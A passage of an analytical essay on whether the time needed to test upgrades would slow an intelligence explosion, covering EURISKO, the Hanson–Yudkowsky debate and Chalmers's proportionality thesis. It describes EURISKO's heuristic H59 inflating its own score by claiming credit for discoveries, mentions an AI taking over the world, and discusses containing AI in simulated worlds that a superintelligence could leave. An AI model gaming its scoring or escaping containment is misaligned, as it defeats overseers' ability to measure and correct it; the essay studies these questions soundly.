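A simple calculation shows whether a delay can produce a gradual takeoff without fine tuning. In this invented case, capability again grows at the rate $kA^r$, and the design work for the first doubling takes a year. The table below gives the time from the tenth doubling to the twentieth, without a checking delay and with a 30-day delay for each doubling.

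| Feedback ($r$) | No checking delay | 30-day delay per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2,400 years | about 2,400 years |
| 0.9 | 28 years | 29 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 11 years |
| 1.1 | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 38 days | 338 days |
| 2 | 17 hours | 301 days |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 300 days |

Without a delay for checking, Yudkowsky is right that the exponent has to be close to 1 for the ten doublings to take between a few years and a few decades. Modest changes either way lead to millennia or hours. With the delay, every exponent of 1.5 or more gives about ten months to a year. The exponent doesn't have to be finely tuned, because any fixed delay turns explosive growth into exponential growth. The process can still stall at low exponents, since the delay doesn't speed it up.

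The pace still depends on the length of the delay. If a soft takeoff means that these ten doublings take between one and fifty years, then with strong feedback the delay must be between about five weeks and five years. That range is far wider than the keyhole Yudkowsky described, though real tests might be too short to fall within it. They could be long enough if the AI relies on real-world feedback that has to play out in real time, a possibility listed in LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*.

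Yudkowsky could reply that an AI would improve its tests too. In an earlier post he had argued that every past optimizer had a "protected level", a part that did the optimizing and that its products could not rewrite. Human inventions, for example, have left the brain untouched. He argued that a self-improving AI would have no such level. It still could not change its machine code, or later the laws of physics, but he said these "would not structure the work". A minimum testing time set by physics would do so, however, although an AI that improves only its own code may need few tests of that kind. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest in that case.

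### EURISKO

Besides the compiler, Yudkowsky cited EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as a process that stopped improving. EURISKO is one of the few real systems in the classic debate that tried to improve its own methods, and Lenat recorded how it checked the results.

EURISKO worked with heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". Lenat's earlier program, AM, had used heuristics to find mathematical concepts but could not invent good new heuristics. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the new program stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could also modify heuristics.

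EURISKO gave each concept a score called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, and a separate score for how useful the concept had been to the program's own work. It adjusted both scores with experience. One application was *Traveller*, a war game in which players design spaceship fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO first gave energy guns a Worth of 500, then cut it to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. It lowered their usefulness score from 500 to 400 because time spent looking for analogies with other weapons had produced little.

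EURISKO also checked new design rules. After each battle, it proposed several rules that could explain why the winning fleet had won. It first compared these rules with records of old battles, which was quick. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, and the whole effort took 1,300 hours of computer time.

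EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone. Each morning, after 12 hours or so of machine time, he had gone through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. The pace of some of the checking therefore depended on how often he reviewed the results.

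The scoring also went wrong. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat could not see why, but eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was difficult to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

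This was a failure of upgrade validation, because H59's score did not measure whether H59 made the program better. Lenat's remedy was a protected level, which Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to do without. But an AI that can rewrite everything can also rewrite its own scoring, so it may have to leave its tests unchanged to learn anything from them.

### Why EURISKO stalled

Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO stopped improving because it had too little optimization power. It was so much weaker than the human who built it that it could improve itself only a little. It also soon used up the few opportunities at each level.

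Another possible explanation is bad scoring. The program may have gone wrong because it kept rewarding the wrong heuristics. H59 is evidence for this, and so is Lenat's constant weeding out of bad heuristics. The fleets are weaker evidence, because the simulation was a good test of what Lenat wanted, which was to win the game. The fleets won by exploiting loopholes. Under one rule, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat pointed out that this taught little about real naval design.

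Most of Lenat's evidence suggests that EURISKO was limited more by a shortage of good ideas than by poor scoring of them. When it worked on mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. It also caught some of its own mistakes. It once loosened a heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or", then deleted the new version because it was triggered more often but never when it was relevant. But it could not come up with any powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

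Lenat blamed the way the program represented its knowledge. AM had succeeded because short pieces of code in Lisp, its programming language, happened to match useful mathematical ideas, so a small random change often produced another useful idea. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes stopped producing useful ideas. Heuristics were even harder to change usefully because some of their parts ran to more than a page of code. EURISKO improved once Lenat had split them into pieces of about three lines. Lenat and Brown likewise concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected and that representation was crucial.

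Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, came to a related view after partly rebuilding both programs. He argued that a program stops making discoveries unless it can build on the new concepts it finds. AM's most impressive step, from lists to numbers, came from a heuristic that could not be applied again to its own output, so it worked only once. This is close to Yudkowsky's single bond. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg stress the labour of entering new concepts by hand for every subject, and Lenat had typed in 146 for the fleet game.

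So Yudkowsky's diagnosis holds up better than one based on scoring alone, although "too little optimization power" is vaguer than what Lenat and Haase found. But weak ideas also make checking more important. In EURISKO's work on microchips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. If a check had wrongly passed just 1% of the rest, about five bad designs would have got through for every good one. A cleverer designer, with one good idea in every five, would need far fewer tests for each success and could tolerate a much less accurate check. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that greater intelligence would overcome what stopped EURISKO.

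Two of Lenat's other findings are less encouraging for a fast takeoff. He noted that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. Changes to how the program made improvements therefore took the most effort to check. A constant factor of ten would only slow growth, but the factor could increase if the effects of a change took longer to appear in a more complex mind.

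Lenat also reported that EURISKO's attempts to modify its own control code, which he had made available to the program so that it could improve it, had "always resulted in bugs". He attributed the bugs to the program's poor grasp of programming, a weakness that modern AI has largely overcome. His other requirement for automated discovery still applies, which is that the program must be able to carry out experiments or simulate them. Simulation is faster, but a simulator contains only what its makers knew. Lenat gave the example of a program experimenting in a Newtonian simulator, which might rediscover Newton's laws but would never find Einstein's.

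## Hanson's objections and how close they come to a checking cost

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and could transform the world, but he doubted that one AI could suddenly leave everyone else behind. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%. He argued mostly from economics and the history of invention, and some of his arguments depend on how people find out which inventions work.

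### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

The Hanson and Yudkowsky collection opens with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. Tool A might help to improve B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. The company asks a venture capitalist for millions and plans to keep its main improvements secret, revealing itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson noted that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

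His real-life candidate was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the right idea decades early and a skilled team, but the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

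Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought good tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

Users can suggest improvements to a toolmaker and, by using the tool, show which improvements work. Hanson mentioned only the insights, but a small insight about a tool is often a test result, such as a user's discovery that a feature slowed them down. A team working alone can try its tools only on its own work, so Engelbart may have been short of trials as well as ideas. The loss of his funding is a simpler explanation for why he got no further, though.

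Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Cutting and pasting makes writing easier, but most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that no software could improve. If Engelbart overestimated the share of the work spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would really be 2%. The laboratory also got most of its technology from outside. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% increase in its productivity speeds up that progress by 0.5%. The reinvestment factor, Yudkowsky's measure of how much further improvement each improvement yields, was therefore far below 1, and growth sustains itself only above 1. He concluded that a project must "swallow as much as possible of the processes driving the FOOM".

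Testing is one of those processes. If outside users try out each tool at their usual pace, testing stays slow however fast the project works. An AI could avoid this by doing its own testing, which is easy when the tool is a sorting algorithm but much harder when the tool's value depends on how people use it.

### Redesigning a city from scratch

Hanson came closest to a checking objection in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a 2010 satire on Overcoming Bias. The land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city brings people together. Yet the city's layout dates from an age of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well. In the satire, some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities and build a much better city. Everyone moves there, and the builders spend the profits on better theories and better cities until they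 take over the world.

Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody expects such a theory. He argued that cities work well mostly because people have got many details right. Building on an empty site might make changes cheaper, but the builders would have to be "damn sure" that they knew "which changes are actually good ideas". He thought the same about minds, whose parts depend on one another much as a city's citizens do, and concluded that both improve best by gradual steps.

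This works as an argument about upgrade validation, though Hanson did not present it as one. When parts depend on one another, whether a change to one helps depends on all the others. Without a theory that predicts this, a designer has to make the change and see what happens. City planners who reroute one bus can compare the traffic before and after, and put the bus back if things get worse. But people who build a whole new city have to get nearly everything right beforehand, because they see only the combined result of thousands of choices, years later, and can't tell from a bad result which choices caused it.

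How sure is damn sure? Suppose a redesign makes $n$ changes, each of which is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single bad one spoils the whole. The chance of success is

$$p^n$$

With 100 changes, being 99% sure of each gives a 37% chance that all of them work, and being 95% sure gives a 0.6% chance. An even chance requires 99.3% confidence in each change, or 99.93% if there are a thousand. A cautious reformer who is right only 90% of the time, but accurately tests the 100 changes one by one, ends up with about 90 improvements.

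These figures are too pessimistic, because engineers can often repair a failed redesign. If exactly one of the 100 changes is bad and engineers can switch off each change independently, they can find the bad one in at most seven tests by repeatedly halving the set of changes that might be at fault. But the more the parts depend on one another, the less often engineers can switch off one change without breaking the rest.

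Interdependence could also make checking take more work as a mind grows. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so if a fixed share of the pairs needed testing, ten times as many parts would require about a hundred times as many tests. Work that increases this quickly can end explosive growth, but good design keeps most parts from affecting one another. Hanson did not discuss whether the parts of smarter minds would be more or less interdependent.

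He also treated the problem as a limit on what designers know, and left out what it would take for them to find out. He wrote that "you just never know enough" for a vast redesign, but someone who does not know can run a test. How fast a mind can improve then depends on how many tests it needs and how long they take. Improvement that is gradual in Hanson's sense can be very fast or slow. If each small change adds 0.1% and takes a minute to make and test, capability more than quadruples in a day. If each takes a week, capability grows by about 5% a year.

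Commenters on Overcoming Bias questioned the comparison. One pointed out that building a new city means moving millions of tons of matter, and that a mistake loses enormous wealth, whereas redesigning an AI means rearranging very little, so its designers can take bolder steps. Another said that a better AI design is also worth nothing until it runs on hardware and many others bring it their problems. A third cited New Songdo, a planned city in South Korea, as evidence that developers can raise the money for a new city and collect the gains. That commenter thought the obstacle was that nobody knows how to make a dramatically better city.

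The most important difference for checking is that software can be copied. Nobody can build a second New York to test a different subway, but an AI could run a modified copy of itself beside the original and delete the copy if it did worse. The comparison with cities therefore exaggerates how hard it is to check small changes to a program. The comparison is fairer when an upgrade requires training a new full-size model, because each trial is then large and expensive.

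### Two posts that do mention testing

"Test Near, Apply Far", a post from December 2008, is about testing theories, though its title could be read as advice to try an upgrade on a small system before using it on a large one. Hanson argued that people who want to understand something remote should rely on concepts that have already proved useful for things nearby. For example, someone who explains the empty regions of the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's theory of optimization, which he thought had too little evidence behind it to support forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before it existed, and Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it.

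A few days later, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson did say that testing would slow AI development. He expected developers to have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did. If they or their insurers feared such harm, they would test for it, "slowing development as needed". Testing for harm is closer to checking an AI's goals than to validating an upgrade, so it would slow only developers who fear the consequences.

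In the same post, Hanson criticised Yudkowsky's growth equations on grounds that would cover a checking cost. He wrote that dozens of factors usually evolve together and that, although many of them speed one another up, the total generally grows exponentially. He argued that anyone who picks two factors that reinforce each other and ignores the rest, "including diminishing returns", can write equations in which growth goes to infinity. The time that tests take is plausibly one of the ignored factors, but Hanson did not name it.

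### A doubling every week to month

Hanson himself forecast rapid growth. He saw the past as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last, starting with animal brains about 600 million years ago and followed by humans, farming and industry. He estimated from the statistics of these transitions that another was likely within a century. It would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double in a week to a month, instead of about 15 years. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. He put the chance that the series would not continue in roughly this way at between a quarter and a half.

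The forecast extrapolates from past growth rates, which already include the time people spent on testing, as Solomonoff's doubling time for computing power did. For the doubling time to fall from 15 years to a month, everything that limits growth has to become about 180 times faster or stop mattering. For it to fall to a week, the factor is about 780. Yudkowsky objected that past growth was a poor guide because its causes would change once machines did the thinking. He meant that growth could be much faster than Hanson expected, but by the same reasoning it could also be slower, because machine thought does little to speed up a test that has to wait for crops to grow or metal to wear out.

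An economy can also double without inventing anything, by making more of what it has. Hanson thought the first machine minds would probably be emulations, computer models of scanned human brains. Once one emulation works, each further copy adds a worker of a type that has already passed its tests. His forecast of rapid growth therefore depends less on checking upgrades than Yudkowsky's scenario does. Still, his expectation that the economy would double every month suggests that he didn't see checking as a strong brake on progress.

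Hanson disputed that the growth would be local, and in "Wrapping Up" he called this "the real sticking point". Even twenty deep insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would multiply its power only about a millionfold, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world.

### Who gains if checking is costly

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided.

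Hanson commented most directly on testing when he explained why decades of computers had not much changed the economy's growth rate. He said innovation depended much more on "having good ideas and trying them out in the right places" than on computation. This treats having an idea and finding out whether it works as separate problems, and implies that faster computers don't solve either. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets and nothing like the algorithm in a human head. That is a fair reply about having ideas, but it doesn't address the need to try them.

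Yudkowsky answered that too, though later and in another context. He said an AI could run controlled experiments on its own mental processes, see which worked better, and copy those into new code. When an audience member objected that taking over the world would still mean dealing with slow people and slow factories, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receiving the finished proteins in 72 hours. But that delay is fixed, and for a mind running a million times faster than a person, it would last more than 8,000 subjective years. If a project needed ten such orders, one after another, it would take a month however fast the AI thought.

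Hanson's side may be stronger if checking an improvement takes a lot of work. He said in the debate that a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people help to improve it. If those users are also testers, an isolated project is at a serious disadvantage. When a thousand teams each try one idea a week and share the results, a team working alone has to try a thousand ideas a week to learn as much.

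An AI could reach the needed numbers by running a thousand copies of itself. This would work well for trying different ideas on tasks with clear answers, but less well for finding faults that show up only in unfamiliar settings, because identical copies doing similar tasks would tend to miss the same problems.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI projects with different designs would find it very hard to trade improvements. If so, they would also learn little from one another's tests, because a change that helps one design may not help another. Hanson expected common standards to solve this problem, as they had in the car industry.

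A delay that affects everyone can still support Hanson's case against a local takeoff. Suppose that a leading project doubles its capability in every round and that its rivals learn its methods 90 days later. If each round takes a day, the leader is 90 doublings ahead, but if each round needs a 30-day test, it is three doublings ahead, or eight times as capable. The lead shrinks because testing doesn't slow the leaks, which come through employees who change jobs and researchers who talk at conferences. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that a faster passage from below human ability to above it makes a local takeoff more likely if all other speeds stay the same, which implies that a slower passage makes one less likely. But if the leader can keep its methods secret, as Yudkowsky said the US National Security Agency does, it still wins, only later.

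Hanson distinguished an AI's content, meaning its small, modular features such as facts and skills, from its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features. A designer can check a piece of content more or less on its own, but a new architecture changes how everything works. Checking should therefore take more work for the architectural leaps that Yudkowsky's scenario depends on than for the steady accumulation of content that Hanson expected. Hanson didn't make this argument. He held that powerful architectural insights were rare, which is a claim about finding them rather than checking them. The city post also complicates the argument, because if all the parts of a mind are as entangled as he suggested there, content will take a lot of work to check too.

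### Hanson's later statements

Hanson mostly repeated the argument from many small innovations in his later writing. In "Debating Yudkowsky", published a few days after the 2011 debate, he added that innovations with a wide scope usually need many small supporting ones, and that more users are generally better. He did not say how long it takes to find out whether an innovation works. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen reasons from Hanson's book for doubting a local explosion. One again compares brains to cities, but none is about testing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again described innovation as mostly "lots of little things". He also thought AI was probably at least a century away, which recent progress has made very hard to defend.

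"Foom Debate, Again", from 2013, contains a different argument, which could also be used against a checking objection. Hanson wrote that dozens of factors have become more or less important to growth over the last few million years, but growth rates have made a large, sudden and lasting jump only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so without a special reason nobody should expect it to cause another jump. By the same reasoning, the cost of checking is one more factor, and anyone who thinks it would prevent a jump needs a special reason too. A fixed delay in every round would be such a reason, if there is one.

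After reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (Overcoming Bias, 2014) how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He argued that a system that performs well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a much better system needs much better versions of them all. Because software is often "fragile and context dependent", he added, much of innovation consists of making new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different settings.

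Fragile software also needs a lot of checking. A module that works in one setting may fail in another, so someone has to test it again whenever the surrounding system changes. Hanson used fragility only to explain why progress takes so many separate pieces of work. One reader of the post drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that an AI "just needs to be better at detecting/correcting its own mistakes than humans". On that view, easy checking would let a single project pull ahead.

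Hanson also wrote in 2014 that people were bad at making software that makes more software. This is no longer true, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code. A single project can now write the thousands of modules much more easily, but it still has to check whether they work together.

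## Chalmers's proportionality thesis, 2010

In his 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers sets out Good's reasoning as numbered premises to make clear what someone must deny to reject an intelligence explosion. Awret (2012), introducing a journal symposium on the paper, credits him with the first detailed philosophical analysis of the idea. Thorstad, a later critic, lists him among the philosophers who have defended the idea at length.

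### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

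Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each line of his argument. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries. "Soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is an example, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. The rest of this step follows from the definition, so "easily" has to cover the work of finding out which changes to the algorithm are improvements.

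Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by induction. The first AI+ is $AI_1$, its creator is $AI_0$, and $\delta$ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, $AI_{n+1}$, is defined as one that $AI_n$ created and that is more intelligent than $AI_n$ by at least $\delta$. The argument depends on a substantive claim, which Chalmers labels (c): if $AI_n$ is more intelligent than $AI_{n-1}$ by at least $\delta$, then $AI_n$ can create a system at least $\delta$ more intelligent than any that $AI_{n-1}$ can create.

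Since $AI_{n-1}$ created $AI_n$, it was able to create it, so by (c), $AI_n$ can create something at least $\delta$ better than itself. If systems do what they are capable of, $AI_n$ creates $AI_{n+1}$, and enough repetitions lead to AI++.

Chalmers calls the assumption behind (c) a proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial in the argument. It doesn't have to hold for all systems or forever. If each system is 20% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 26 steps are enough.

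The induction includes only successful upgrades, because a system that is no better than its creator does not count as $AI_{n+1}$. It also leaves out the work of telling successes from failures.

### G and G′

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers also gives a version that does without it. Let $G$ be a number that measures some ability, such as programming. Let $G'(x)$ be the highest $G$ of any system that $x$ has the capacity to create. $G$ is then a self-amplifying parameter, starting from us, if two conditions hold. People must be able to create a system with a higher $G$ than their own, and in the line of ever-better systems that follows, $G'$ must rise at least in proportion to $G$:

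$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)} \quad \text{whenever} \quad G(a) > G(b)$$

Suppose human programmers score 100 and create a system that scores 120. Their $G'$ is then at least 120. The new system scores 1.2 times as high as they do, so its own $G'$ is at least 1.2 times 120, or 144. After $n$ steps, the score is at least $100 \times 1.2^n$.

For the explosion to matter, abilities other than $G$ must rise too. Chalmers requires only that, for any given level, a high enough $G$ would raise them above it. If $G$ is programming ability, it might do this for some kinds of reasoning.

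These definitions don't require anyone to know the scores. A system that scores 120 may create one that scores 144 and be unable to rule out that the new system scores 108.

### Ten candidates

Suppose a designer that scores 100 produces ten candidate successors. One scores 120 and the other nine score 90, but the designer cannot tell which is which. Its $G'$ is at least 120, since it has just created a system with that score. But if it picks a successor at random, the expected score is only 93. The chance of picking the right candidate three times in a row is one in a thousand.

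$G'$ measures the best system a designer can create, whether or not the designer can recognise it as the best. If every designer in the line produces candidates in these proportions, $G'$ is always 1.2 times $G$, as the thesis requires, but the expected score falls by 7% each round.

Suppose the designer has a test that judges each candidate correctly 90% of the time. If it picks at random among the candidates that pass, and repeats the tests if none pass, it finds the better one about 61% of the time and the expected score is about 108. If it tests every candidate three times and goes by the majority, it succeeds about 88% of the time and the expected score is about 116, assuming the errors are independent. How much of the possible 20% gain it can expect depends on how much testing it can do, although $G'$ is the same in every case.

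The designer could also avoid choosing among the ten candidates. Chalmers concludes only that a superintelligent system will exist, so the designer could run all ten and let each design ten more. One line of descent would improve by 20% every round. But by the 26th round there would be $10^{26}$ systems to run. Long before that, someone would have to switch some of them off and would need a test to decide which.

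Natural selection tests candidates through survival, and most of them die. Chalmers mentions evolution as a possible case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but says in a footnote that by "creation" he means something more direct.

### When creating includes selecting

In another footnote, Chalmers explains that having the capacity to do something means that one will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. This excludes a designer that might produce a better system once in a million attempts. The designer with ten candidates still qualifies, because it produces a better system every time it tries, even though it cannot reliably put that system in charge of the next round.

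The capacity to create a better system sometimes includes the capacity to select one. A programmer who removes a redundant calculation from a program knows before running it that the new version does less work. A designer with an equally good theory of minds would know before running its successor that it was better, so it would need only one candidate.

Without such a theory, $G'$ needs a different definition, such as the highest $G$ that a system can reliably achieve in its successor using only the tests it can run in a given time. The proportionality thesis would then be that better designers are proportionally better at designing and testing combined. This is fairly plausible for programming, since good programmers also tend to be good at testing programs. It is less obvious for abilities that take years to become apparent.

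*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who objected that Chalmers confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Chalmers had already granted that more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Walsh's distinction leaves out a third ability, telling whether an attempted improvement has worked.

Language models provide some evidence about whether this ability keeps up. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines a model as having a "generation-verification gap" if it can write several answers and reliably choose one better than its average answer. The designer in the example has no such gap.

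In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with four billion parameters used its own feedback to get better at easy logic puzzles about two or three people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. Without the correct answers, it struggled to train itself to solve puzzles with six to eight people. A smaller model often changed correct solutions to wrong ones, while models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct answers.

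The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the gap is not universal and describes models that can correct an error in a user's text but miss the same error in their own.

Larger models check better, which mildly supports a proportionality thesis that includes checking. But the four-billion-parameter model's ability to check failed on the harder puzzles, where it needed new skill, and an intelligence explosion would consist of steps that need new skill. All of these results concern single answers, and judging a successor takes many answers.

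### Obstacle or defeater?

Chalmers describes three kinds of obstacle to an intelligence explosion, which he calls structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles would keep any interesting ability from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have a limit close to the human level, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. With a correlation obstacle, an ability would explode without increasing the abilities people care about. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which he divides into lack of motivation and unfavourable circumstances.

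The cost of checking could belong to any of these groups. It is a structural obstacle if better designers need disproportionately more tests to find a better successor, because returns then diminish. It is a correlation obstacle if the available tests measure programming but not scientific judgement, because designers will then select for programming, and judgement may not improve with it. It is a manifestation obstacle if tests use up all the computing power, or if a cautious system refuses to rely on a successor it hasn't tested.

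Chalmers saw that one of these boundaries was unclear. In the footnote on capacities, he writes that "resource limitations might be classed on either side of this line" between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it. He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes.

Suppose an AI must check candidates in a thousand trial runs to pick out a better successor, but has computing power for only a hundred. If this shortage means that the AI lacks the capacity to create a better successor, claim (c) is false of it and the induction stops. If the shortage is only an unfavourable circumstance, (c) can still be true. The AI still fails to improve, but this does not refute the conclusion, which is that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters".

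Chalmers mostly took the second view. The main text of his paper lists resource limitations as an unfavourable circumstance, and in his 2012 reply to the symposium he again counts them as defeaters. He admits that most feedback loops in nature slow down or stop for lack of resources such as energy. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and later systems to find more. He thinks something similar applies to money and social resources. He does not mention the computing power or time that trials take, and more energy and money would do little to shorten the trials.

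The first view seems better for ordinary testing. Chalmers insists that a defeater can't be just anything that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial. A nuclear war might never happen, but every round of improvement needs some way of finding out what worked. Assuming that tests take no time or resources therefore goes beyond assuming reasonably favourable circumstances.

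Hutter (2012) keeps the qualification in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, where he repeats Chalmers's list of obstacles and then assumes for the rest of the paper that there are no defeaters. The only structural obstacle he then discusses is a possible upper limit on intelligence. He notes that engineering difficulties might stop the process well before it reaches physical limits, but anyone who follows him in setting defeaters aside will probably set aside the cost of tests too.

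### Arriving, and arriving soon

Chalmers points out that the induction doesn't specify how long each step takes, so the claim that AI++ will follow "soon after" AI+ needs an extra premise. He adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own, so each later step should be much quicker than the step from humans to AI+. This is a weaker assumption than the endless doublings of the speed explosion.

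In the premise, "our own" hardware means the brain. The premise is therefore a good reason to expect designers that think faster than people, but it gives little reason to expect faster trials. Researchers already run their trials on computers, so a faster designer would wait as long as they do for the same run on the same chips.

A checking delay therefore mainly threatens the claim about timing, since twenty-six rounds will end eventually, however long each one takes. To finish within 30 years, each round can take up to about 14 months on average, including design and building. The limit falls to about ten weeks for finishing within five years, and to about six and a half hours for finishing within a week. Slow tests can be compatible with the reading Chalmers adopted, "within decades", but not with the faster readings he attributes to others.

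Superintelligence might never arrive if checking became impossible rather than just slow. If successive designers could no longer tell better candidates from worse ones, however much effort they spent, they would be in the same position as the designer choosing at random.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers offers speed as a fallback in case algorithms can't get much better than ours. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and says it would be many levels beyond us. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, because much of that time was spent building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, and the scientists had to explode a bomb in the desert to test their plutonium design. Such a being could do the physicists' thinking in a second, but the production and the test would take much longer.

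### Diminishing returns and hill-leaping

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a 10% gain in intelligence is less likely to start a series of shrinking gains than to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. Even among humans, he says, a fairly small difference in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person would design nothing of importance.

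The example supports the claim that slightly better minds can have far better ideas. It is weaker evidence about testing, since other people also had to build the machines and get them to work. A designer with more good ideas needs fewer tests for each success, as EURISKO's microchip work suggested, but more ambitious ideas may take longer to test. Chalmers doesn't discuss which effect is larger.

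He also considers whether a process of small improvements might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve. He thinks this unlikely because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible routes to a better design. An AI designer could also use what he calls "hill-leaping", in which it identifies a promising kind of mind quite different from the current one and moves directly to it.

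When there are more ways to change a design, more changes could improve it, but the designer also has more bad changes to rule out. The designer can do this easily if it can calculate which changes would be improvements, as neural network training does for small changes to a network's parameters. A large change made all at once is harder to check, as with Hanson's new city on an empty site, because if the result is bad, the designer may not know which part of the change caused the problem.

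Chalmers has a better defence, since he remarks that the thesis has to hold only for some class of systems. A designer could keep to minds that are easy to test, for example by changing one separable part at a time. The explosion would then need an unbroken path of easily tested designs to superintelligence. Assuming that such a path exists is stronger than assuming a path of better designs, and Chalmers gives no argument for it, though it isn't absurd given how many designs are possible.

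### Tests in a simulated world

Chalmers does discuss testing at length as a safety measure. He proposes creating the first AI and AI+ systems in virtual worlds, where people can study their behaviour in many environments before giving them access to ours. In principle, several generations of AI systems could design their successors inside the simulation. He concludes that no simulation could hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but thinks the method would help in the early stages.

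The virtual world is meant for checking whether the systems' goals are benign. It would be a poor place to validate many upgrades, because Chalmers wants to keep information about humans and our world out of it. A system's skill at designing virtual machines might be easy to measure there, but its skill at medicine would not.

Chalmers describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers would give each generation a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study it before deciding whether to continue. He says this might slow the explosion significantly. He also imagines a crisis in which someone has to create a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. He recognises that examining each generation takes time, but he applies the point only to values.

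### The 2012 symposium

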